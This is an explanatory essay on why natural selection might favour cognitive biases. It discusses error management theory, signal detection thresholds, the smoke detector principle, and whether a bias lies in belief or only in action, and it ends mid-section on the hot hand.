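# Why evolution might favour self-flattering beliefs and quick decisions over accuracy

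## What a bias is, and why natural selection might keep one

A cognitive bias is a systematic error of judgment, which people make in the same direction, so their mistakes do not average out. Psychologists have catalogued many such biases. Natural selection shaped the human mind, so evolutionary biologists and psychologists ask why these biases exist. Some answer that certain biases helped our ancestors survive and have children more than accuracy would have.

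A woman walking in a wood sees something long, dark and thin across the path and jumps back, but it is a stick. A student gets a bad mark and tells his friends that the examiner set an unfair paper. The walker's mistake lasts a second, but the student's may last for years and, unlike hers, it flatters him. Psychologists call his habit self-serving attribution, which means crediting success to oneself and blaming failure on circumstances.

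Self-flattering beliefs and quick decisions both look like defects. People act on their beliefs, and someone who acts on a false one will usually do worse. McKay and Dennett, in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, call this the default presumption and support it by quoting the psychologist Steven Pinker, who points out that a freezing person finds no comfort in believing that he is warm. A student who never learns that he revised too little will probably fail again. A true belief can occasionally be fatal, as in the philosopher Stephen Stich's imagined case of a man who knows the right departure time, catches his plane and dies when it crashes. But selection works on what happens reliably over many lives, and knowing the right departure time does not reliably lead to death. An evolutionary case for bias has to explain why being wrong in one particular direction would regularly help people survive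 or reproduce.

### The terms

Fitness is an individual's expected contribution to later generations, and natural selection favours traits only for their effect on it. Because fitness is expected rather than actual, if lightning kills one of two identical twins, the survivor was no fitter than the other. Food, money and true belief matter only so far as they raise fitness, and having more of them doesn't always do so. In *The evolution of error*, Johnson, Blumstein and colleagues give the example of small birds, which take more risks over food as dusk approaches. Suppose such a bird needs four more seeds to live through the night. One bush always yields three seeds, while another yields either none or five, with equal chances. The second bush yields fewer seeds on average, two and a half, but it gives the bird its only chance of surviving the night.

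Anyone who has to decide whether something is there can make two kinds of error. A false positive, or false alarm, is acting as if the thing is there when it is not, as when a walker jumps back from a stick that she takes for a snake. A false negative, or miss, is failing to act on something that is there, as when she steps on a real snake.

Bayesian belief is the probability that the available evidence and the prior frequencies justify, and it serves as the standard of accuracy. In *The Paranoid Optimist*, Haselton and Nettle (2006) suppose, for illustration, that nine in ten objects that could be either snakes or sticks are sticks. If we also assume that eight in ten snakes and two in ten sticks look curved, then of every hundred objects, eight snakes and eighteen sticks look curved. A walker who sees a curved object should therefore put the chance of a snake at 8 in 26, or about 31%. This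 is the best estimate her evidence allows, but she will still be wrong quite often because the evidence is poor.

A cognitive bias, strictly, is a systematic departure of belief from the probability that Bayesian reasoning would assign given the evidence. A walker has one if she feels 60% sure of a snake every time she sees a curved shape, when the evidence supports a lower probability. McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, insist on the Bayesian standard because a looser one would count everybody as biased. For example, a person who thinks it unlikely that the next pope will be a talking horse has lopsided beliefs, but they are reasonable.

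A behavioural bias is a tendency to make one kind of mistaken choice more often than another, whatever the chooser believes. Suppose the walker has the correct estimate of 31% and jumps at every curved object. Over a hundred objects she makes eighteen false alarms and two misses, so her behaviour is heavily biased towards false alarms even though her beliefs are accurate.

A heuristic is a simple rule for deciding from little information, such as "jump at anything curved". *Adaptive rationality* (Haselton, Bryant and colleagues, 2009) describes the rule of picking whichever option one has heard of. When asked whether San Diego or San Antonio has more people, most German students correctly choose San Diego, the more familiar name. American students know both cities, so they cannot use the rule and are more likely to get it wrong.

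### How a bias works and why it exists

The student may blame the examiner because he wants to think well of himself, so he dwells on the odd third question and gives little thought to the evenings when he did not revise. This is motivated reasoning, in which the conclusion a person wants to reach steers their reasoning. It may be an accurate account of what goes on in his head, but it does not explain why human beings have minds in which failure hurts and that hurt influences how they reason.

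Biologists call an explanation of how a trait works proximate, and an explanation of why it exists ultimate or evolutionary. Nesse (2018), in *Tinbergen's four questions*, traces the distinction to the biologist Ernst Mayr and its expansion to the ethologist Niko Tinbergen, who in 1963 divided each type of explanation in two. The resulting four questions ask how a trait works, how it develops in a lifetime, how it arose in the species' ancestry and what it does for survival and reproduction. Haselton and colleagues apply the distinction to students who remember more of their academic successes than of their failures. The mechanism is the wish to keep a good opinion of oneself. The function, if there is one, would be that students with that opinion perform better, and that better performance brought our ancestors allies and mates.

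The two kinds of answer are compatible, but evidence for one is not evidence for the other. Experiments showing that people protect their self-esteem would not show that doing so ever left anyone with more descendants. It also matters how people come to have a bias. Van Eyghen (2022), in *Cognitive Bias*, contrasts accounts on which most biases belong to the general human make-up with accounts on which people acquire them during their lives. If the student picked up his excuse from his classmates, selection may have shaped his capacity to learn from them but not the excuse itself.

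### Three ways in which error could pay

Some mistakes do more harm than others. If a snake bite does fifty times the harm of a wasted jump, a walker should jump at a 31% chance of a snake, and at a much smaller chance too. According to error management theory, natural selection favours minds that, in cases like this, lean towards whichever error did their ancestors less harm.

A belief can also change what happens. Suppose the student has a 40% chance of passing the resit if he judges himself accurately, because he gets discouraged and revises half-heartedly. If he believes his chance is 70%, he works harder and raises it to 55%. He still overestimates his chance by 15 points, but it is 15 points higher than if he had been accurate. His belief may also influence his friends, who may go on treating him as clever if they hear a confident excuse, and he may tell it better if he believes it.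 This is the idea behind evolutionary accounts of self-deception.

A useful error can also be unflattering. *Learning leads to bounded rationality and the evolution of cognitive bias* models individuals who learn how much to invest in a common project, and defines each one's bias as its perceived quality minus its true quality. Perceived quality determines how much of a burden investing feels like to the individual, while true quality determines how much fitness it loses by investing. An individual that underrates itself therefore finds investing more of a burden than it is, and invests less. If its partners respond by investing more, it benefits from underrating itself.

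The remaining reason is that accuracy takes time. With effort held fixed, quicker decisions are more often wrong, which is known as the speed-accuracy trade-off. Imagine a bird sorting seeds from grit. It judges a speck correctly 80% of the time if it takes one second, and 95% of the time if it takes three. In a minute, it could make 60 quick judgments and get 48 right, or 20 slow ones and get 19 right. Even if every mistake cancels one success, the quick judgments come out ahead, 36 to 18. Accuracy also takes energy. A blowfly uses 8% of its energy on its retina, according to *Environmental complexity and regularity shape the evolution of cognition* (Turner, Morgan and Griffiths, 2024). In the paper's model, where better senses use more energy, an animal with poor senses can still do well if it is biased in the right direction, because the bias limits the more harmful errors even while the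 total number of errors stays high.

Each of these reasons holds even when the others don't apply. A walker with all the time she wants, whose beliefs can't change whether she is looking at a stick or a snake, still does best to lean towards the less harmful mistake. The student's confidence could raise his marks even if overrating and underrating himself were equally harmful and he had a year to think about it. The bird gains from deciding quickly even though its two errors are equally harmful and its beliefs have no effect on the grit.

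Evidence for one of these reasons therefore does little to support the others. To test whether unequal penalties cause bias, an experimenter can change the penalty for each kind of mistake and see whether people make more of the less penalised kind. That would not show whether confidence helps students. To test that, someone has to raise or lower students' confidence without changing their ability, then count how many pass. To test the effect of time pressure, an experimenter can penalise delay and see whether people decide sooner and make more mistakes. Haste alone should produce more errors of every sort, without tilting them in the student's favour, so it doesn't explain why his quick judgments flatter him.

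More than one of these reasons may explain a real bias. Johnson and colleagues suggest that selection might have favoured a distorted belief over an accurate belief paired with a cautious policy partly because the distorted belief is faster and uses fewer resources. For example, a walker who simply sees a snake does not have to calculate the odds that it is one.

### Adaptation, by-product, artefact

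An adaptation is a trait that exists because it raised the fitness of those who had it. Many biases may not be adaptations, and the most common alternative explanation is that they are by-products of something useful. McKay and Dennett illustrate this with a car mirror that makes the traffic behind look farther away than it is. Drivers accept the distortion for the sake of a wider view, but the distortion itself does not help them. By contrast, an imaginary alarm clock sets itself ten minutes ahead during the night to get its owner out of bed. It helps only because it shows the wrong time and its owner believes it. By McKay and Dennett's criteria, only a bias like the clock's counts as an adaptive false belief.

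Hindsight bias seems to be a side effect of a useful process. People who learn how an event turned out tend to misremember their earlier forecast as closer to the outcome than it was. Haselton and colleagues attribute this to memory updating itself with new information, which overwrites the old guess.

Some apparent biases may not be errors. Haselton and colleagues class some famous findings as artefacts, produced when researchers set problems in unnatural formats or score answers against the wrong standard. Suppose the student who blames the examiner is good at his subject. He gets bad marks on 10% of fair exam papers and 60% of unfair ones, and 20% of papers are unfair. After a bad mark, the chance that the paper was unfair is 0.12 out of 0.20, or 60%, so he is right to suspect the examiner. A weaker student, who gets bad marks on 50% of fair papers and 90% of unfair ones, should put the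 chance at only 31%. If both make the same complaint, a researcher who only counts complaints will find bias in both.

Evolution also leaves plain faults, because selection can only modify what already exists. The human retina, for example, sits back to front, which creates a blind spot in each eye. Haselton and colleagues expect such flaws to be rare or minor in the mind. They may be right, but they infer this from how well other organs work, and no one has counted the mind's flaws.

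### What would show that a bias is an adaptation

An evolutionary model of a bias should at least show that the biased individual leaves more descendants than one who holds accurate beliefs and acts on them in the best way. Suppose a walker judges the chance of a snake correctly but jumps only when a snake is more likely than not. She will get bitten, and a walker who sees snakes everywhere will do better, but only because her rule for jumping was bad. McKay and Efferson argue that against an accurate opponent who also acts in the best way, a distorted belief gains nothing merely because one kind of error does more harm than the other. Something else, such as the resources the necessary brain tissue would use, must prevent individuals from forming Bayesian beliefs. Marshall, Trimmer and colleagues (2013), in *On evolutionary explanations of cognitive biases*, judged that the proposals of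 the time, which relied on overrating one's chances in a conflict or on deceiving oneself to deceive others better, were still lacking in crucial respects.

An adaptive explanation of a bias should predict where the bias appears, which direction it takes and where it stops. People judge a drop to be greater from the top, where they could fall, than from the bottom. General inaccuracy in judging distance would not predict this difference, though the two views also differ in other ways that could explain it.

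Behaviour that looks like the product of an evolved bias can have a simpler cause. Efferson, McKay and Fehr (2020), in *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs*, point out that a woman who treads carefully around a dark, thin object may have an evolved oversensitivity to snakelike shapes, or may just know that snakes are worse than sticks. Their experiment varied what each error cost in the task and, separately, used a prime, a cue meant to trigger a supposed evolved tendency to detect hidden agents behind events. The costs changed people's choices, but the prime had no detectable effect. A weak prime could explain that result, and their own model implies that the effects of a biased mind on behaviour may be hard to detect. Still, the experiment shows how much present incentives can affect choices without an evolved bias.

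The last requirement is a measured benefit. The evidence on people is nearly always indirect, since marks, moods and incomes are at best proxies for number of descendants. The benefit also need not exist today. Haselton and colleagues describe a computer foraging game in which players decided when to leave a food patch using rules that suit clumped food, even when the food was spread evenly or at random. They take this as a sign that our minds are built for a world where plants and animals mostly clump. The argument is reasonable here because ecologists have measured how species are distributed. Without such independent evidence, one could excuse any failure by appealing to a past environment.

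McKay and Dennett tested a range of candidates against their criteria and accepted only positive illusions, the habit of overrating one's own qualities, control and prospects. *It is likely misbelief never has a function* (2010) questions whether even these qualify. Wilson and Lynn (2010) think that adaptive minds rely heavily on false beliefs, but they find the case for positive illusions weak. The philosopher Anneli Jefferson challenges the claim that over-optimism evolved because success brought large benefits and failure did little harm. She finds conceptual problems in fitting that theory to the data, as well as evidence against it.

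## Why unequal costs make one-sided mistakes pay

A walker who cannot always tell a snake from a stick will make some mistakes, but she can choose how many needless jumps to accept to avoid one bite. Psychologists had a general method for such choices by the 1960s, and evolutionary researchers later adopted it.

### Signals and noise

The method comes from signal detection theory, which grew out of research on perception. Suppose a listener must report whether a faint tone sounded in a hiss. The hiss sometimes resembles a tone and sometimes drowns one out, so she will make mistakes however carefully she listens. The number of mistakes depends partly on her sensitivity, meaning how well she can tell a tone in the hiss from the hiss alone. It also depends on her criterion, the strength of impression at which she answers "yes". If she lowers it, she catches more tones but also reports more that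 never sounded. Haselton and Buss (2003) point out in *Biases in Social Judgment* that nobody can minimise both kinds of error at once.

Turner and colleagues illustrate the difference between discrimination and bias with the reed warbler, a bird that often finds cuckoo eggs in its nest. A warbler's discrimination is how well it can tell a cuckoo's egg from its own by colour, and its bias is how readily it throws out an egg of a given colour. A warbler that could always tell the eggs apart would not need a bias.

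### When it pays to jump

Suppose the walker, having weighed the evidence, puts the chance of a snake at p. Let F be the cost of a false alarm and M the cost of a miss, each counted as the extra loss compared with choosing correctly. If she jumps, the chance that she has jumped for nothing is 1 − p, so jumping costs her (1 − p) × F on average. If she walks on, she treads on a snake with probability p, which costs her p × M on average. Jumping is the better choice when

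p × M > (1 − p) × F, which rearranges to p > F / (F + M).

If a needless jump does as much harm as a snakebite, a person should jump only when a snake is more likely than not. If a bite does 50 times as much harm, she should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1/51, or just under 2%.

The likelihood ratio measures how strong the evidence is. It is the probability of seeing the evidence if the thing is a snake, divided by the probability of seeing it if the thing is a stick. For a curved shape in the wood of the earlier example, it is 0.8/0.2, or 4. Multiplying the odds of a snake before she looked by the likelihood ratio gives the odds afterwards. With nine sticks to every snake, the odds start at 1 to 9, and jumping is the better choice once they exceed 1 to 50. The likelihood ratio therefore has to exceed 9/50, or 0.18, so she should jump even at a shape that is five times as probable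 if the thing is a stick as if it is a snake.

Haselton and Nettle, who use this example, write that at this point "no snake" is over five times likelier than "snake" given the evidence. That is true of the likelihood ratio, which leaves out the fact that sticks were nine times commoner to begin with. Once she counts that too, the odds are about fifty to one in favour of a stick, so the rule is far more jumpy than their sentence suggests. (Their graph rests on slightly different payoffs, so its thresholds do not quite match the ones here.)

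Here is how three simple rules perform across 100 objects in this wood, ten of them snakes, when a bite is 50 times as harmful as a jump.

| Rule | False alarms | Misses | Total mistakes | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never jump | 0 | 10 | 10 | 500 |
| Jump at curved objects | 18 | 2 | 20 | 118 |
| Jump at everything | 90 | 0 | 90 | 90 |

The rule that makes the fewest mistakes does the most harm overall, and the one that makes the most mistakes does the least. Even a straight object has a 2.7% chance of being a snake, which is above the threshold for jumping. If a bite did only ten times as much harm as a jump, the threshold would rise to 9%, and she should jump only at curved objects.

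Some of this literature uses "bias" in an unusual sense. Haselton and Nettle call a decision unbiased if the person accepts whichever state makes the evidence more probable, so any threshold other than a likelihood ratio of 1 is a bias. By that definition, a walker who takes into account that sticks are more common than snakes is biased against judging that she has seen a snake, even if the two mistakes cost the same. A Bayesian would say that she was reasoning properly. Unequal costs add a bias in behaviour rather than belief, though Haselton and Nettle do not make that distinction because they count behaving as if something were true as believing it.

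### From good design to evolved design

Psychologists Martie Haselton and David Buss named error management theory in 2000. Its claim about our ancestors goes beyond the arithmetic, and they set three conditions for it. The judgment must involve real uncertainty, it must have repeatedly affected fitness over evolutionary history, and one of its two errors must have reduced fitness more than the other over that history.

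Nesse, a psychiatrist, had applied the same reasoning to the body. Coughing, vomiting, pain and anxiety are defences, and most do little harm compared with what they prevent. He compares them to a smoke detector, whose false alarms over burnt toast people tolerate because they want it to go off at every fire. In *The smoke detector principle*, Nesse (2018) gives the example of an animal that hears what might be a lion. If fleeing uses 100 calories and an attack does harm equivalent to 10,000, the animal should flee whenever the chance of a lion is above 1%. This threshold is the loss from responding divided by the loss from the harm. It agrees with F/(F + M), because an animal that flees uses 100 calories whether or not there is a lion, so a false alarm loses it 100 calories and a miss loses it an extra 9,900.

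Nesse concludes that 99% of such flights will be false alarms. That figure applies only to noises exactly at the threshold. The animal also flees from louder noises, which come from lions more often, so the overall share of false alarms is lower. Nesse's *Natural selection and the regulation of defenses* gives a fuller calculation. In one case, a tenth of all cues come from real dangers, a miss does about a thousand times as much harm as a response, and the average danger cue is two standard deviations stronger than the average harmless one. At the best threshold, the animal reacts to 91% of harmless cues and misses only 4 in every 10,000 dangers, and 89% of its alarms are false.

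Nesse finds that if the animal's senses were sharper, with the two averages four standard deviations apart, 65% of alarms would still be false, which he considers only a small improvement. He adds that the animal would react to harmless cues as often as before, but this can't be right. With nine harmless cues to each dangerous one, 65% false alarms means that it reacts to about 21% of the harmless cues, so sharper senses would prevent most of its wasted flights. Selection can reduce the cost of error by improving the detector as well as by adjusting the threshold.

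The simple rule also treats each decision as independent of the others. Suppose a bird loses five minutes' feeding each time it flees from a shadow. It can safely do this twice a day, but it may starve if it does it fifty times, so the fiftieth false alarm does far more harm than the first. *The evolution of eavesdropping on heterospecific alarm calls* models birds and other animals that listen to each other's warnings. It starts with the standard assumption of fixed payoffs, then lets fleeing run down an animal's energy reserves. *A systematic review and meta-analysis of unimodal and multimodal predation risk assessment* notes that uncertainty about a predator can favour over-reaction in some cases, while in others a full response does a forager too much harm.

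### When the false alarm is the dear mistake

The formula can also favour doubt. Haselton and Nettle imagine a woman judging whether a man would stay and help to raise a child. If she wrongly doubts him, she loses a good partner, at a cost of 5. If she wrongly trusts him, she may have to raise the child alone, at a cost of 30 in one version of the example. The false alarm here is trusting a man who would leave, so F is 30 and M is 5, and she should trust him only if the chance that he is sincere exceeds 30/35, or 86%. If 60% of men are sincere, as they assume, she should trust him only if his conduct is more than four times as likely from a sincere man as from a deserter.

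Haselton and Buss looked for this doubt by asking 168 women how much commitment various acts of courtship would show in a man, and 121 men how much they would mean by the same acts. For most of them, such as buying jewellery or saying "I love you", the women saw less commitment than the men professed. Women also saw less than men did when both judged a third man, so the gap was not just each man's good opinion of himself. But the comparison is between two sets of opinions, and if men in general overrate male constancy, the women may simply have been right. (Men judging women's sexual interest lean towards belief, as the theory predicts.)

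Scientists usually think it worse to announce a false discovery than to overlook a true one, so they set their statistical tests to be sceptical. With fever, there are reasons to err in either direction. A little too much fever does less harm than a little too little, but above a certain temperature seizures become likely. Nesse argues that where excess can be catastrophic, a body that cannot control its response precisely should aim somewhat below the level that would otherwise be best.

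### Coughs and fevers

If defences are set to go off too readily, doctors should be able to suppress many of them safely, and most patients who take drugs for pain, cough, fever or nausea do come to no harm. Sometimes, though, the body needs the defence. Suppressing a cough after surgery can lead to pneumonia, and patients with Shigella, a bacterial infection of the gut, should not take drugs that stop diarrhoea. Blocking a fever prolongs chickenpox only slightly, and when Nesse wrote, nobody knew how it affected influenza.

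Being able to suppress a cough safely is weaker evidence of a false alarm than it looks, because the body may have other defences that do the same job. Nesse allows for both explanations. *Cytokine storms, evolution and COVID-19* points to a harder test, severe infection, in which doctors have long suspected the immune system of overreacting. Apart from corticosteroids in adults with severe COVID-19, drugs that modify the immune response have mostly failed or done harm in sepsis and severe viral infections. Excessive responses may therefore be rarer than doctors suppose. These patients have a real infection, though, so the failures are better evidence about how strongly the body should respond to a real threat than about how often it should raise a false alarm.

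Panic attacks fit the principle better. They closely resemble the response that helps an animal escape a predator, but they nearly always happen when there is no predator. A person who has had one tends to become more prone to another, which would make sense if each attack had been a response to a narrow escape. In a city, this increasing sensitivity can leave a person afraid to go outside, and Nesse regards panic disorder as a possible case of a useful adjustment escalating out of control.

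### Sounds that seem to arrive early

Hearing provides more direct evidence, because an experimenter knows exactly where a sound is. Haselton and Nettle review experiments in which the psychologist John Neuhoff and his colleagues moved loudspeakers on cables. Listeners judged that sounds of rising intensity approached faster than matched falling sounds receded, and that the rising sounds were nearer when the two were equally far away. *Looming sounds are perceived as faster than receding sounds* (Neuhoff, 2016) reports two further studies that found the same difference in perceived speed. Listeners in these studies were also better at telling the speeds of approaching sounds apart, so their hearing was both more sensitive to these sounds and more biased about them.

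Neuhoff's explanation is that a listener who gets ready too early wastes a little effort, while one who gets ready too late may be hit. If so, people who need longer to get out of the way should allow themselves more time. In *Strength and Physical Fitness Predict the Perception of Looming Sounds*, Neuhoff, Long and Worthington (2012) found that weaker listeners, and those with a higher heart rate during recovery (a sign of poor aerobic fitness), responded sooner and left a larger margin of safety. Fit and unfit people differ in other ways too, so this correlation doesn't prove the explanation. But fitness roughly indicates how much danger a late warning would put each listener in, and the researchers measured it independently of the bias.

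Not every test has come out this way. People often remember a moving thing as having gone a little further than it did. If hearing errs on the side of safety, listeners should remember an approaching sound as having ended louder, and so nearer, than it did. *No error on the side of safety* (2026) found no such shift in two experiments, one with pure tones and one with more complex sounds. The paper proposes an alternative explanation based on prior expectations about speed. The null result doesn't overturn the biased judgments of distance and speed found in several other experiments, but it counts against the idea that people apply a safety margin to every approaching sound.

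Researchers also dispute whether the effect has to do with threat at all. Approaching things usually get louder and larger together, and people could learn to attend to them without ever being in danger. *Threat-related corticocortical connectivity elicited by rapid auditory looms* used recordings of the brain's electrical activity and found that frontal regions usually associated with threat and fear were heavily involved in processing approaching sounds, even when listeners only had to say which way a sound was moving. This favours the threat account, though frontal regions do much more than respond to danger.

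### Other animals

Ethologists had their own version of the argument, the "life–dinner principle" that an animal feeding near predators does better to miss a meal than to lose its life. Turner and colleagues give the example of a jellyfish, *Aglantha digitale*, which senses predators by touch and escapes by swimming away fast. This sense sometimes errs. Fleeing when there is no predator uses a lot of energy, but staying near one may be fatal.

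Johnson and colleagues collect several such models, few of which cited each other. Bouskila and Blumstein modelled animals that can estimate the risk of predation only roughly, and found a range in which overestimating the risk does little harm and animals that do so die less often than accurate ones. In Wiley's model of animal signals, a receiver may do best by being easily fooled, which he called adaptive gullibility, or by ignoring many genuine signals, which he called adaptive fastidiousness, depending on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Foster and Kokko showed that selection can favour hiding at a rustle that hardly ever means a predator, as long as hiding occasionally saves the animal's life. Their model leaves out beliefs, so the result would apply to a bacterium as well as to a person.

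Many people reached the same result independently, which shows that the logic is sound. Their agreement is poor evidence about how real animals set their thresholds, because the result comes from mathematical models in which the modellers chose the costs.

### Why people may be both fearful and hopeful

"Better safe than sorry" and "nothing ventured, nothing gained" give opposite advice. Haselton and Nettle argue that a well-designed mind would follow both, and they call a person with such a mind a paranoid optimist. When a noise might be a predator, wrongly believing in danger does less harm than missing a real threat. When a hunter wonders whether he can catch an animal, wrongly expecting success may do less harm than wrongly expecting failure. If a wasted trip loses him 1 unit and a missed animal loses him 20, he should set out whenever his chance of success is above 1/21, or about 5%.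 In both cases he leans towards the belief that makes him take an action with little to lose. We call the first bias pessimism and the second optimism only because the first concerns harm and the second gain.

The argument from unequal costs suggests that people should be pessimistic about events they can't control and optimistic about what they can do themselves. Haselton and Nettle cite an analysis of more than seventy life-satisfaction studies from nine countries, in which people tended to think their own lives were getting better and life in their country was getting worse. People also think they are less likely than average to have a car accident when they are driving, but not when they are passengers. The second finding is more useful because the road and the accident are the same and only control differs. The first could also be explained by people knowing their own lives directly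 and their country largely from the news.

People tend to underestimate their chance of falling ill, whereas the theory seems to predict that they would worry too much about a harm like illness. Haselton and Nettle reply that people are overestimating how well their own precautions work, and that taking useless precautions is a less harmful mistake than neglecting useful ones. They may be right, but they offered this interpretation after they knew the result. If people had overestimated their chance of illness, that would have been counted as another example of the smoke detector principle.

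### Can it explain anything?

A theory that explains both fear and confidence, and both trust and doubt, may be one that no observation could contradict. Johnson and colleagues add to this worry by suggesting that most if not all psychological biases fit the theory. They reason that two opposite errors have almost certainly never been equally harmful, so some bias should exist everywhere. But if every bias counts in the theory's favour, finding one doesn't test it. Anyone can infer from the direction of a bias that the opposite error must have been more harmful, then use that harm to explain the bias.

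Fox (2024), in *Error management theory and the ability to bias belief and doubt*, accepts that people may inherit biases in perception and in responses such as disgust, but rejects inherited biases in belief about things people cannot directly perceive, such as whether a man is sincere. Women past the menopause and women especially keen on a committed relationship do not show the usual doubt about men's commitment, which suggests to Fox that women learn the doubt from the consequences a mistake would have for them in their own circumstances. He calls the theory of inherited belief biases unfalsifiable because, however many biases turn out to be learned, its defenders can always hope to find one that isn't.

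Fox's evidence doesn't separate the two views as cleanly as he thinks. Haselton and Nettle also expect evolved biases to vary with circumstances, so a doubt that fades when pregnancy is no longer possible could be an inherited response to a change in the woman's body. Fox also keeps the rule about costs. In his account individuals learn the costs and set their own standards of evidence, whereas in error management theory selection sets much of the standard in advance.

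The two accounts lead to different predictions where today's costs differ from ancestral ones. In experiments that Haselton and Nettle describe, people saw pictures and received electric shocks, then overestimated how often the shocks had come with pictures of snakes and spiders. They did not do this for flowers, mushrooms or damaged electrical outlets, even though damaged outlets are a more likely source of shocks. If people had learned their fears from modern dangers, they should have overestimated at least as much for the outlets. This supports an inherited readiness to fear certain animals, which Fox could accept, but it does not show that doubts about suitors have the same origin.

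To avoid circular reasoning, researchers can measure the costs independently of the bias, then use them to predict its direction and rough size. Fitness and hearing are one example, and diet is another. Many omnivorous animals will avoid a food after a single bout of sickness, even one that comes long after the meal, because refusing a safe food usually costs less than eating a poisonous one. Vampire bats eat only fresh blood, which is unlikely to poison them, and a bat that avoided blood would have nothing else to eat. As these costs predict, the bats do not form such aversions. This is only one species, but researchers can work out the costs from how it lives, and the theory would have been in doubt if the bats had readily formed aversions.

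Independent estimates of the costs can also show that an alarm is too sensitive. Nesse gives the example of towns that forbid parking beside fire hydrants, although the chance that a fire engine will need a particular hydrant on a given day is less than 1 in 100,000. He suspects that the lost parking is worth so much that a town would be safer if it put meters there and gave the money to the fire department. For the body, he proposes giving graded doses of a bacterial toxin and recording the fever at each dose, or doing the same with stomach poisons and vomiting. That would show where the threshold is, but judging whether it is in the right place also requires knowing how much harm a failure to respond would have done. Nesse thinks this is difficult to estimate even for a simple flight from a predator, because it depends on how often predators attack and how easily the animal can get away.

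## Is the belief that is biased, or only the action?

A walker who jumps at a 3% chance of a snake may know that she is probably looking at a stick. Haselton and Nettle nevertheless use error management theory to explain cognitive biases. McKay and Efferson objected in 2010 that this kind of caution doesn't require a biased belief, and their objection seems to weaken much of the evidence for evolved biases.

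### A man who knows his chances

McKay and Efferson use George Clooney as their example. Suppose a missed opportunity would be so much worse for him than a slap in the face that he will approach any woman who is at least 1% likely to welcome him. Suppose also that 2% of women would welcome him, and that he knows this. He then approaches every woman he meets, and 98% of them slap him. Someone watching would conclude that he greatly overestimates his appeal, even though his estimate is exactly right.

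The argument behind the example has three premises. A chooser who wants to do well should keep the total harm from her errors low, even if that means making more of them. To do this, she needs a probability and an estimate of how much harm each error would do. The best probability she can use is the Bayesian one, because it takes in all her evidence. It follows that when one error is more harmful than the other, a person with accurate beliefs who weighs the harms properly will make the less harmful error often and the other seldom. This pattern is therefore no evidence that her beliefs are distorted.

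McKay and Efferson think error management theory can make a new claim, that people's bias towards the less harmful error sometimes rests on beliefs that differ from those Bayesian reasoning would give, and that selection favoured those beliefs because of the behaviour they produced. Without this claim about beliefs, the theory would add little to expected utility theory, the standard economic account in which a chooser weighs the value of each outcome by its probability.

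Behaviour alone can't show whether a belief is biased, because different changes of mind can lead to the same act. If Clooney starts to approach more women, he may have come to think that they like him more. He may instead have come to mind missed chances more, or have decided that a slap would do him little harm where he is, unlike on the red carpet at the Academy Awards, where it might hurt as much as a missed chance. He could even have become less confident that women like him, if he had also come to mind missed chances enough to outweigh his doubts.

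### Why a small difference in costs goes a long way

Let z be how many times worse the more serious error is than the less serious one. The threshold from the snake example, F/(F + M), then becomes 1/(1 + z), which is how likely a danger or opportunity must be before it is worth acting on.

People don't apply a threshold exactly. They make mistakes, especially when two options are nearly equally good. McKay and Efferson therefore also work out how sure a fallible chooser must be before she takes the safer option nine times in ten. The last column uses the amount of error they chose for their illustration.

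| Dearer error costs | Threshold for a perfect chooser | Needed by a fallible chooser |
|---|---|---|
| the same (z = 1) | 50% | 87% |
| 2 times as much | 33% | 58% |
| 3 times as much | 25% | 43% |
| 10 times as much | 9% | 16% |
| 20 times as much | 5% | 8% |

The perfect chooser's threshold falls by 17 percentage points when the worse error goes from being as harmful as the other to twice as harmful. It falls by only four when the worse error goes from ten times to twenty times as harmful. McKay and Efferson conclude that a large tendency in behaviour does not usually require a dramatic difference in harm.

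This is true when the probabilities people face are spread over the whole range, but less true of rare dangers. If the chance of a snake is 3%, the walker should ignore the object whether a bite is as bad as a needless jump or twice as bad. She should jump only when a bite is about 32 times as bad. Small differences in how bad the two errors are matter most for middling uncertainties, such as whether a stranger is friendly.

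### What would make a false belief worth having

A distorted belief can produce exactly the same behaviour as a cautious policy. Suppose a bite is 50 times as bad as a jump, and the chance of a snake is 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. An accurate walker jumps because 5% is above her threshold of 2%. A second walker acts only on what seems more likely than not, but her fear multiplies the odds by 50. The odds become 50 to 19, so she feels 72% sure of a snake and jumps too. The two walkers will always jump at the same objects.

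The difference appears when the second walker uses her belief for something else. Suppose both walkers also eat snakes, and it is worth throwing a stone at anything at least 20% likely to be one. The accurate walker ignores an object that is 5% likely to be a snake, while her fearful companion wastes stones on sticks. McKay and Efferson make a similar point about the approaching sounds in the last section. Getting out of the way early is useful, but a listener who knows when the thing will arrive can do that by leaving a margin, so she gains nothing by misjudging the time.

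So the theory must also assume that some constraint prevents people from forming Bayesian beliefs. If a listener's estimates are going to be wrong anyway, she does better if they err on the early side. McKay and Efferson say that Haselton and Nettle never mention this assumption, and they consider two possible constraints. The mind may be general-purpose, so that improving its judgment in one domain worsens it in another. This is hard to reconcile with the view, common among evolutionary psychologists, that the mind is a collection of specialised modules, since selection could then perfect each one separately. Or the nerve tissue needed for Bayesian inference in most domains may require too many resources. McKay and Efferson leave it to others to judge whether either explanation is right.

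Marshall and colleagues separate cognitive biases, which concern what an individual believes, from outcome biases, which concern how well its behaviour serves it. They hold that outcome biases are suboptimal but that cognitive biases can be optimal. The woman who jumps at 90 sticks to avoid ten snakes has a strong behavioural bias but no outcome bias, because jumping every time is the best thing she can do. On this view, a false belief can survive selection if it leads to the right behaviour. Marshall and colleagues add that evidence about cognitive biases is hard to collect because they are something the individual experiences. They suggest that biologists may have to study how the mechanisms behind behaviour evolved, and what limits those mechanisms impose, before they can explain such biases.

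McKay and Dennett had asked for examples of beliefs that could not be reduced to a prudent policy of action. Haselton and Buss replied in *Error management theory and the evolution of misbeliefs* (2009) that many of the biases the theory describes probably do involve false beliefs. They give the example of a man who overrates a woman's sexual interest in him. His mistake could motivate him to court her and help him overcome his fear of rejection. In some cases, it could make an uninterested woman interested.

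The first two benefits supply the missing constraint. A man may know that his chances are 2%, and that 2% is enough to make trying worthwhile, and still be too afraid to cross the room. But this doesn't explain why selection didn't just make him less afraid. Perhaps the fear protected his standing in a small group where everyone would hear of a rebuff. In that case rebuffs did serious harm, whereas the argument began by assuming that they did little. The third benefit doesn't depend on one kind of mistake being more harmful than the other, because the man's belief itself changes his prospects.

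### How to catch a biased belief

One way to separate belief from action is to give both errors the same consequences. Wilke and Barrett did this with the "hot hand", the expectation that successes come in streaks. Participants searched for fruit and other resources in a computer game, and after each hit or miss they predicted the next result. They earned the same for every correct prediction and lost nothing for an incorrect one. They expected streaks, although the hits and misses were as random as coin tosses, and they kept expecting them as they played.

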